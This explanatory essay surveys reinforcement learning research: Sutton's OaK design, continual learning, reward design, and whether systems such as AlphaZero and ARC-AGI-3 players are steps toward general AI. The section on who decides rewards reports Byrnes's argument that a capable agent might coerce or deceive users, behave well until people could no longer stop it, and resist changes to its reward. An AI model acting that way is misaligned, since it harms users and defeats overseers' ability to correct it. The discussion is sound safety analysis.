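Sutton has long favored learning from experience. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first and then holds them back. He argued that search and learning do better in the long run because they keep improving as computers get faster. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) gives one of his examples: vision programs that learned to process images did better than programs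 in which people had coded skills such as finding edges.

Many people cite the essay as a reason to build bigger language models. Sutton thinks these models both illustrate the lesson and ignore it, since they use enormous computing power but depend on what people have written. He accepts that prior knowledge and learning don't have to conflict, but says that in practice they always have. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and may not apply to the next 70. The lesson is therefore a reason to bet on learning from experience, but it doesn't prove that the bet will succeed.

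Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed make a more direct argument, the "big world hypothesis", in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Even the two largest AI systems could not fully model each other. An agent therefore has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. For example, a new employee has to learn what their particular clients like, which nobody could have taught them in advance.

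Javed uses the same reasoning against training in simulators that people build. When his interviewers pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, he replied that this takes a large team of engineers to correct the simulator whenever it turns out to be wrong. Sony's engineers did this for their table tennis robot. Javed wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience, so that the agents can correct any errors without help.

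The hypothesis gives good reason to think that an agent must keep learning, but not that the learning has to change the network's weights. A language model could keep notes about its clients and read them before each conversation. Javed accepts that some knowledge can be stored this way, but thinks some changes are too fundamental to be handled with notes. For example, some people who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, and have to replace a lifelong skill by learning, over two or three years, to walk by watching their feet.

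### Are language models a dead end?

Sutton objects that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also argues that they have no goal, so nothing makes one reply better than another, and that their weights don't change when something unexpected happens in a conversation. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports another complaint, from June 2026, that generative AI can't evaluate its own output and so can't make real discoveries.

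Patel disagrees and sees imitation and learning from experience as closely related. A language model in training guesses the next token, finds out that it was wrong and adjusts, which Patel calls "very short-horizon RL". Some simple mathematics supports him. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of p. Copying adjusts the weights to increase log p. If the model instead guessed at random according to its probabilities and received a reward of 1 for the right token and 0 for any other, its average reward would be p, and RL would adjust the weights to increase that. The two adjustments are related by

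∇p = p ∇log p

where ∇ (the gradient) is the direction and strength of the push on the weights. Both methods push the same way, but the push from reward is weaker by a factor of p. If p is 0.001, it is a thousand times weaker on average.

For a single token, then, the difference is one of degree, but it becomes a difference in kind when actions affect what happens next. In pretraining, the next word in the text is the same whatever the model predicts, so training provides no information about what would have followed from the model's own prediction. Sutton makes this point when he says that predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

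Patel's more practical argument is that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, or prior, so it gets some answers right and can then learn from reward. Sutton answers that a prior has to be a first guess at some truth, and that a language model has no truth to check its guesses against. But this applies only to pretraining. Once a program checks the model's proofs, there is a right answer to check against, so the pretrained model is a prior by Sutton's own standard. Sutton replies that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. Physical Intelligence's robots count against that reply, because they first copied people folding shirts and then improved by practising with real shirts.

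They also disagree about how children learn. Patel thinks that children learn a great deal by imitation, and that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Sutton accepts the seal example but considers such learning a small addition to trial and error. No one shows a baby which muscles to move, and a child who hears "Paris" still has to discover how to make that sound. They could both be right, because a child can learn the goal by imitation and the movements by trial and error.

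Sutton doesn't want every machine to start from nothing either, and he expects people to copy an experienced agent and let the copy keep learning. His complaint that language models stop learning in use is the one Patel largely accepts.

### OaK: a child and a rattle

Sutton's proposed design for a continual learner is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". As Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes it, the agent learns a model of the world and plans with it, and it creates its own abstractions in five steps. Sutton illustrated the idea in a lecture at MIT in May 2026 with a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next. If one of the toys were a rattle, the steps might go like this:

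1. **Feature.** The child's perception combines simpler signals into something it can recognise, such as the sound of the rattle.
2. **Subtask.** The child sets itself the problem of making the sound happen again. Nobody has asked it to.
3. **Option.** By trial and error, it finds a way of behaving that solves the problem, along with a point at which to stop: grasp the toy and shake it until it rattles.
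4. **Model.** It learns what usually follows from doing this. After about three seconds there is a rattling sound, and its father comes over.
5. **Planning.** It uses such predictions to choose what to do next, including combinations it has never tried.

Planning with options uses a longer-range version of the rule for values:

value of an option = R + γᵏV

Here R is the discounted reward that arrives while the option runs, k is how long the option lasts, and V is the value of the situation it leads to. Suppose a cuddle from the father is worth 1, γ is 0.9 per second, and the rattle is under a blanket. Shaking the rattle takes three seconds and ends with the cuddle, so it is worth 0.9² = 0.81 when the child picks up the rattle. Pulling the blanket away takes two seconds and brings no reward, so the whole plan is worth 0.9² × 0.81, or about 0.66. Crying also brings the father, but it takes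 eight seconds, so it is worth only 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

The child can work this out with two predictions for the first plan and one for the second. Planning each muscle movement separately would take hundreds of predictions. By planning, the agent also learns which features are useful, and it can build new features from them. For example, "getting father's attention" might become a feature. Sutton hopes that the same process could extend from muscle movements to planning a flight between cities, and that the core of the design could fit in about five pages of code.

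OaK is still mostly a plan. Researchers have no settled way to build useful new features from old ones, and a baby hears and sees far more sounds and shapes than it could turn into subtasks. MuZero learns a model and plans with it, so Sutton's claim to Sequoia Capital that no AI system yet does this is too strong. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend, because each step in MuZero's plans is a single move.

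The most urgent gap is continual learning. According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every component of the design has to keep learning, and ordinary deep networks are bad at this. At MIT, Sutton said that researchers had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and "we don't have it yet". He gave this as the main reason he could not show large-scale examples of OaK.

### Forgetting the old and failing to learn the new

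A network that keeps learning can lose what it knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

Forgetting happens because different skills share the same weights. Suppose a robot estimates how tightly to grip a cup by adding two weights, one that applies to all cups and one that applies only to paper cups. It has handled only china so far, so the weights are 10 and 0. Then it meets a paper cup, which needs a grip of 4. The error is 4 − 10 = −6, and each weight changes by its step size (another name for the learning rate) times the error:

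| Step sizes (all cups, paper cups) | New weights | Grip for paper | Grip for china |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 7 and −3 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 9.94 and −5.94 | 4 | 9.94 |

In both cases the robot now handles the paper cup correctly, but with equal step sizes it has also loosened its grip on china and may start dropping mugs. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size and having the network learn those step sizes. Most weights would then barely change when the network encounters something new. One way to learn the step sizes is to raise a weight's step size when successive corrections move it in the same direction, and lower the step size when they cancel out.

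Companies can already update a model in use by averaging over a lot of data. Javed's example is Cursor, which makes programming tools. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and makes one large update to the model that completes their code. This reduces forgetting, but it doesn't let one user teach the model something specific. Javed also doesn't think engineers could apply the new methods to an existing language model. He thinks they would have to train one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn during training.

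Loss of plasticity has a different cause. A network starts with varied random weights, which give it many possible features to develop, but training gradually uses up that variety. Sutton and his colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, works like ordinary training except that it keeps replacing a few little-used units with new, randomly weighted ones, while keeping units that prove useful.

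Their study, published in Nature in 2024, trained networks on long series of tasks. Networks trained with standard methods eventually learned new tasks no better than a very simple network would, while those trained with continual backpropagation kept their ability to learn. BBF, the Atari program that reached human-level scores in two hours, used a cruder version of this remedy by resetting parts of its network. But BBF could use stored experience to relearn what it had lost, and Sutton wants to do without stored experience.

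This is good evidence that lost plasticity can be treated, but a network that can still learn may forget most of what it learned before. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and hopes to combine a remedy for it with the one for lost plasticity within a couple of years. Nobody has yet shown that the combination works in a large network.

It isn't clear how to measure success. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that standard RL theory is about finding the best fixed policy and then testing it, often by restarting the same task many times. A continual learner has no final policy and can't start over. They propose to judge it by its regret in the situations it met. If an agent can expect an average return of 6 from those situations, and some fixed policy would have brought 7, its regret is 1. A good learner's regret should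 shrink towards zero. This measure doesn't assume that the world stays the same, but Bowling and Elelimy concede that it can't rank two agents, because each meets different situations.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, where they had worked on the Atari-playing robot, and founded Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab's "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters (adjustable weights) that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

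Javed admits that this is impossible today, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton argues that it will become possible, assuming that computers double in efficiency every 18 months. At that rate, they would become only about 10 times as efficient in five years, but about 100 times as efficient in ten, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20. Javed believes that the right algorithm would already need less than 2,000 watts, but he and Sutton have not demonstrated one.

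Oak Lab's first result is much smaller. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own* reports that Sutton and Javed tested NetworkIDBD, a method for learning step sizes, on data that mixed a real pattern with noise. NetworkIDBD found the pattern, while the standard training method spread its corrections over every weight and fitted the noise. NetworkIDBD also learns from each moment without storing or replaying data. That would be an advance on the Atari robot, which took three-quarters of its training examples from stored experience. But filtering out noise is only one ingredient of continual learning, and the test doesn't show that an agent can acquire one skill after another. Javed expects the new approach to perform worse than existing ones before it performs better, and thinks the large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept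 that.

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Fortune (2026) calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever. The company aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), an announcement by its law firm, Cooley. Its approach to computing is the opposite of Oak Lab's. The company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). Its news so far has been about money, chips and hiring rather than research results.

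The superlearner is a more radical idea than the one in Silver's essay with Sutton, in which a small amount of human data still guides agents. AlphaZero could start from nothing because even random games against itself produced some wins to learn from. Beginners rarely succeed so easily in the wider world. An agent that has to discover all knowledge will need environments in which clumsy first attempts are sometimes rewarded, and if people have to design those environments, the agent will still depend on human knowledge.

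### Who decides what to reward?

An agent that learns for years from heart rates and exam results will pursue whatever its reward measures. Silver and Sutton recognise that one fixed measure won't do for a general assistant, so they propose a reward that changes with the user's wishes. A neural network would take in the agent's dealings with the user and the world, and output a single number. In a simplified version, the reward for "improve my fitness" might be

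reward = w₁ × steps walked + w₂ × hours slept

Learning then happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent acts to increase this reward, and at the upper level, the system adjusts w₁ and w₂ to increase the user's satisfaction. If the reward at first depends mostly on steps, the agent might learn to send the user out walking at midnight. The user complains, the system gives sleep more weight, and the agent learns to stop.

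Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward gradually in this way. For example, an agent told to make paperclips would change course when people showed concern, long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

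Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on how to give this kind of agent safe motives, agrees that such agents could become extremely capable and that language models are probably not the main route to them. But he thinks the proposed reward would make them dangerous, and that nobody, including him, yet knows of a reward that wouldn't.

Byrnes's central objection is that adjusting the weights helps only if some setting of them is safe. A powerful agent rewarded for its user's fitness could do best by forcing the user to exercise. If sleep is added to the formula, the agent has a reason to control the user's sleep as well. Byrnes argues that even a clever method for choosing among combinations of a hundred such measures doesn't help if every combination has a bad outcome. Including the user's satisfaction doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can also raise that by deceiving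 or threatening the user.

Silver and Sutton's best answer is that people would notice and correct the agent, as engineers do now when a program finds a silly way to score points. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, and to produce impressive and profitable systems, before it fails. An agent that plans well will plan around corrections it expects, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. For example, it might behave well until people could no longer stop it.

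The agent may also learn to want something other than what its reward measures. Many people refuse an addictive drug, even though it would feel very rewarding, because they judge the choice by their present values and don't want those values to change. That is sensible for a person, but an agent with the same attitude could resist the adjustments to its reward that Silver and Sutton rely on.

Byrnes does not expect kindness to appear by itself in such agents. A language model picks up much of its considerate behaviour by imitating people. An agent that learns only from reward can watch someone queue for ice cream and learn how to get ice cream without wanting to wait its turn. In his view, people want to wait their turn because evolution built social instincts into their reward function, and nobody knows in detail how those instincts work. So leaving out human data, which Silver sees as a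 way past the limits of that data, would also remove the main source of decent behaviour in today's models.

The weakest part of Byrnes's case is his claim that every available reward is bad, which he supports with examples rather than a proof. Silver and Sutton's reward is a neural network that could learn something subtler than a weighted sum of steps and sleep. But they don't explain how it would learn to judge plans that no user has seen, and a user's complaint afterwards doesn't help if the plan can't be undone. Byrnes says that rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but also give up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, since some very capable people are also kind, and has urged Silver and Sutton to look for one.

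## Whether these systems are steps toward general intelligence

Silver, Sutton and Byrnes disagree about whether agents that learn from reward would be safe, but all three expect such agents to become very capable. Other researchers mostly accept that a program has mastered Go and that a robot can fold shirts, but doubt that these results have brought general intelligence any closer.

### What "a step toward" can mean

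Someone who calls AlphaZero a step toward general intelligence may mean that a general system will contain something like it. They may mean that AlphaZero is further up than earlier systems on a scale that includes human-level AI at some higher point. Or they may only mean that its success is evidence that the approach isn't hopeless.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Temporal-difference learning could be an essential component of a general system even if no program that uses it is general yet, just as a rocket engine tested on the ground gains no height but will be part of the finished rocket. A program could also be more general than earlier ones without using any method that a fully general system will need. The claim that the approach isn't hopeless is the easiest to support. TD-Gammon provided evidence for it in the 1990s, and each later success has added less.

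How much a success reveals about generality depends on whether a narrow system could have managed it too. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(success | general) / P(success | narrow)

Suppose an observer gives odds of 1 to 9 that a new system is general. If it wins at chess, the odds should hardly change, because a program built only for chess would also win. Now suppose it quickly learns a dozen games that its makers have never seen. If a general system would do this 90% of the time and a narrow system 1%, the odds rise 90-fold, to 10 to 1.

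### The monkey in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research for almost half a century. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he attacked the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum towards AI since their first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

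The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). It can be set out like this:

1. People greet narrow successes as first steps towards general AI. They did so with the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3.
2. A narrow success is such a step only if narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum.
3. The record counts against a continuum. In the 1980s, programs built from experts' rules failed in situations that the rules didn't cover. Deep networks learn shortcuts that work on their training data and fail elsewhere.
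4. What these systems lacked was common sense, meaning basic knowledge of objects, space, causes and other people, and the ability to apply it to new situations. A system can do a narrow task without it.
5. So success at a narrow task is no reason to think that general intelligence is closer.

Premise 2 is true of the claim about a scale but not of the claim about components. An engine on a test stand is not partway to the Moon, but a rocket still needs an engine to get there. Premise 3 fits the game-playing programs well. KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level and still loses to a trick that an amateur can learn. Premise 4 is the most testable. In 2021 Mitchell wrote that nobody knew how to give machines the basic knowledge that infants have. ARC-AGI-3, a test described below, uses games that require some of that knowledge, and machines now do very well on it. A critic can always find some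 other missing piece of common sense, but that makes the premise hard to refute.

Mitchell also warns about misleading names. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised programmers to call a piece of code "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. "Reward" and "curiosity" are names for numbers in a program. Psychologists use the same words for animals, but that isn't evidence that machines and animals work alike. The dopamine recordings are better evidence because they let researchers compare measured quantities.

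Mitchell also disputes the assumption that intelligence can be separated from a body, emotions and culture. She doubts that a machine could be superintelligent and care only about paperclips. If she is right, the pebble collector in *Reward is enough* could not exist, and designers could not choose an agent's reward independently of its intelligence. Her evidence is that intelligence is closely connected to the other three in people, which doesn't show that the separation is impossible in machines.

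### One performance and the competence behind it

Roboticist and iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks explained why people overestimate machines in his 2017 essay "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions". If a person says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that people don't eat Frisbees. A program that produces the same caption may lack this knowledge. One performance is a good guide to a wide range of a person's abilities, so we wrongly judge machines the same way.

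A single success or failure is a poor guide to a machine's other abilities. Marcus complained that readers wrongly thought OpenAI's robot hand had worked out how to solve a Rubik's cube, which was inferring too much from a success. It is just as easy to infer too much from a failure. A person who scored as badly as BBF did at Private Eye would probably be bad at video games in general, but BBF beat the human tester at 12 other games.

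### Methods that carried over

The main reply to Dreyfus and Mitchell is that the same methods keep working on new problems, which would be unlikely if each success were a separate trick. AlphaZero learned three board games with the same method. OpenAI used the same training code for a video game and a robot hand. Researchers found the Disco57 learning rule using Atari games, and it then worked on NetHack. Actor–critic learning, an idea from 1983, was used to train the table tennis robot.

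This supports the claim that RL will be a component of general AI, but it doesn't show that any of the trained systems is general. In most of these cases, only the method transferred to new tasks, not the learned skill, and engineers did much of the work by providing a new reward and simulator each time. More recent systems are more general. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 does several chores with one network, and the language models behind the proofs of 2026 can do far more than mathematics.

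### Reward in every possible world

To say how far along a scale a system is, researchers need a scale. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth.

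The formula defines intelligence as the ability to maximise reward, which is the RL view. Every environment in the sum takes in actions and returns observations and rewards, and an agent is intelligent to the extent that it collects reward in many of them. But the formula doesn't favour RL as a method, because it counts only the reward and not how the agent learned to get it. An agent that planned brilliantly from inborn knowledge could score highly, although it would still need to learn something, since it isn't told which environment it is in.

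No program can calculate K for every environment, and its value also depends on the programming language. The weights also make complex environments count for almost nothing. If the rules of chess take 5,000 bits to write down, perfect play adds at most 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ to an agent's score. A world in which pressing the same button always brings a reward counts for vastly more. Legg and Joel Veness estimated scores for simple agents in 2011 by sampling small random programs as environments, but nobody can work out where AlphaZero or a person would fall on the full scale.

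### How quickly a system learns something new

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its averages and weights, his formula is roughly

intelligence = skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

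One measure of intelligence divides the skill a player reaches by the sum of its prior knowledge and its practice. If two players reach the same standard at chess, one after 1,000 games and the other after a million, and each player's prior knowledge counts as 1,000 games, the sums are 2,000 and 1,001,000. The first player is then about 500 times as intelligent by this measure. AlphaZero's 44 million practice games would count heavily against it. Legg and Hutter's measure would penalise it only for the reward it lost while learning.

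Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, applies the idea in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games launched in March 2026. In each turn-based game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private.

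The score for a level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is roughly the median number for people who completed the level. There is a small bonus for beating the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that completed the first three with twice the human number of actions would get 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 10%.

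People score 100% by definition, because ten people tried each game and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. A user called momom2 on the forum LessWrong objected that this guarantees a high human score and leaves the average person's score unknown. The objection is right about the 100% figure, because people who gave up don't affect the baseline, but it matters less now that machines score near the top.

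At the launch, the best language model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. The standard-setup scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which reports results announced on 4 December, and the highest scores for the three language models come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Player | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 100%, by definition |
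| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Tufa Labs, winner of the 2026 competition (separate private games) | – | 72.6% |
| StochasticGoose, RL agent (three preview games, 2025) | – | 12.6% |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The companies' setups also preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's setup, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for the position, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and for moving guards. This is model-based learning within a single game, and it happens in notes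 and programs while the network's weights stay fixed.

Astra is efficient only in the number of actions it takes. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried. The score also leaves out what the player learned beforehand, although prior knowledge and experience make up the entire denominator of Chollet's formula. A language model is trained on trillions of words. Keeping the games private prevents a company from training on them, but not from training on thousands of similar games of its own. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests. People also bring a lifetime of experience and millions of years of evolution to the games, so nobody has a clean comparison.

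### Why pure RL does badly on unfamiliar games

StochasticGoose, built by the company Tufa Labs, is the closest thing to a pure RL agent with a published official score. It won a 2025 preview competition by using a small network to learn which actions would change the screen, then trying as many promising actions as it could, hoping to find a solution. Its score of 12.6% is not directly comparable with the later scores because it played only three hidden games from the preview.

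An agent that starts from nothing gets its first clear reward only when it completes a level. Apart from some easy opening levels, ARC Prize aimed to choose levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The score for a level is based on the square of the ratio of human actions to the agent's actions, so even an agent that needed only 2,000 actions for a level that takes people 20 would get 0.01%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring the ratio strongly favours planning over trial and error. Bookman found in a Stanford student project, *Learning Priority Functions for Graph-Based Exploration in ARC-AGI-3*, that PPO, the standard RL algorithm that also did badly on Physical Intelligence's shirts, had too little data to do well on one of the games.

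Tufa Labs itself later changed its approach, and its entry for a prize in June 2026 used a small open language model that played by writing and running Python code. The team found that hand-built tools hurt the model's performance and that letting it improvise worked better.

Learning from reward during the game is a poor way to do well at ARC-AGI-3, but RL may still have contributed to the best scores. The laboratories train their leading language models with RL before the models play these games. DeepMind's AdA also learned slowly from reward first and then adapted quickly to new tasks. Nobody has published scores for the same language model with and without RL, so its contribution here is unknown.

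The success is Bayesian evidence of generality, because a system built for one task could not have learned dozens of unfamiliar games, but it doesn't prove that the models are general. According to The Decoder, Chollet argued at the launch that general AI, if it is possible, will eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can. But something less than general AI might solve it too. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but not general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike the real world. It plans a new test for early 2027 that will require new ideas. That is reasonable, but if ARC Prize adds a harder test whenever a machine solves the current one, the results can't show how far AI still is from general intelligence.

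### Predictions that can be checked

Optimists and sceptics have both made predictions with dates or definite limits. Mitchell collects many of the optimistic ones. Dreyfus made a sceptical one, according to his opponent Papert (1968), who mocked him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* for arguing that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough for table tennis. More recently, the blogger Alberto made a forecast in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by extending the trend in ARC-AGI-3 scores when the best OpenAI model was at 7.8%.

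| Date | Source | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines will do any work a man can do within 20 years | Wrong |
| 1961 | Claude Shannon | Something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years | Wrong |
| 1967 | Hubert Dreyfus, according to Papert | A computer-controlled arm will be too slow for table tennis | Wrong: Sony's Ace has beaten professionals |
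| 2008 | Shane Legg | AI will pass human level in the mid-2020s | Depends on the definition |
| 2016 | Business Insider | 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 | Wrong |
| January 2022 | Yann LeCun | No model trained on text will learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong: chatbots could explain this by 2023 |
| May 2022 | Gary Marcus | In 2029 AI will still be unable to cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen | Not yet due |
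| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize | People will keep their lead over AI in action efficiency | Wrong by September 2026 |
| July 2026 | Alberto | On the current trend, AI will master ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year | Right |

This sample is biased, because Mitchell was looking for failed optimism and Papert for foolish pessimism. Still, optimists have mostly been wrong about when machines would be able to do everything, while sceptics have mostly been wrong about which particular things machines would be unable to do.

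Dreyfus could accept both kinds of error. He could argue that if a machine plays table tennis without general intelligence, the game never required it, so passing that limit was not a step toward general AI. This defence works well for a single task but gets weaker as one system passes many unrelated limits, because the tasks that need no general intelligence eventually include most of what people meant by the term.

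Forecasts that give probabilities are more informative than single dates. In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel asked AI researchers for the years by which they thought human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being developed. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. His range remains plausible, whereas Simon's prediction failed completely in 1980. However, one person's forecast can't show that the method behind it was sound.

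### LeCun's cherry on the cake

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks RL will be a small component of general AI. In a 2016 lecture, he compared intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict unlabelled data, such as the next moments of a video, is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and RL is the cherry. He argued that an occasional reward provides only a few bits of information, while a video provides millions. Ord made a similar point about language models, and both arguments are open to the objection that bits are a poor measure of usefulness.

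LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out the alternative, an agent that would learn a model of the world mostly by watching. The model would predict an abstract description of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf. A built-in cost function would measure how bad a situation is for the agent, and a trained critic would estimate future costs. To act, the agent would predict the results of several courses of action and choose the one with the lowest expected cost. Such an agent could foresee that pushing a cup off a table will break it, while a model-free agent would have to learn this by trial and error.

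The cost that LeCun's agent would minimize is a negative reward, and its critic is a value function. LeCun therefore keeps the RL problem but rejects trial and error as the main way to solve it. His plan is closer to Sutton's than their public statements suggest, because Sutton's OaK design would also learn a model and plan with it. They differ over how the agent should get that model. Sutton wants the agent to learn it by acting, because watching a video doesn't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

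Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which came out of LeCun's programme, suggests that a system can learn a great deal by watching. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recorded robot movements, without any rewards. It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. Given pictures of the goal, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, succeeding between 65% and 80% of the time. But the tasks were short, and the system needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, which is far too slow for table tennis or even an Atari game.

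As in LeCun's cake analogy, pretraining comes first and supplies most of the information language models learn from. But RL, the cherry on his cake, seems to matter more than he suggested, since it probably accounts for much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. LeCun also considers language models the wrong foundation because they learn from text instead of from the physical world. Their mistakes about pushed tables are no longer good evidence for this view, but the limits of robots still support it to some extent. The language models that now outplay most people at unfamiliar games are given the rules and positions as a grid, and no robot can yet cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
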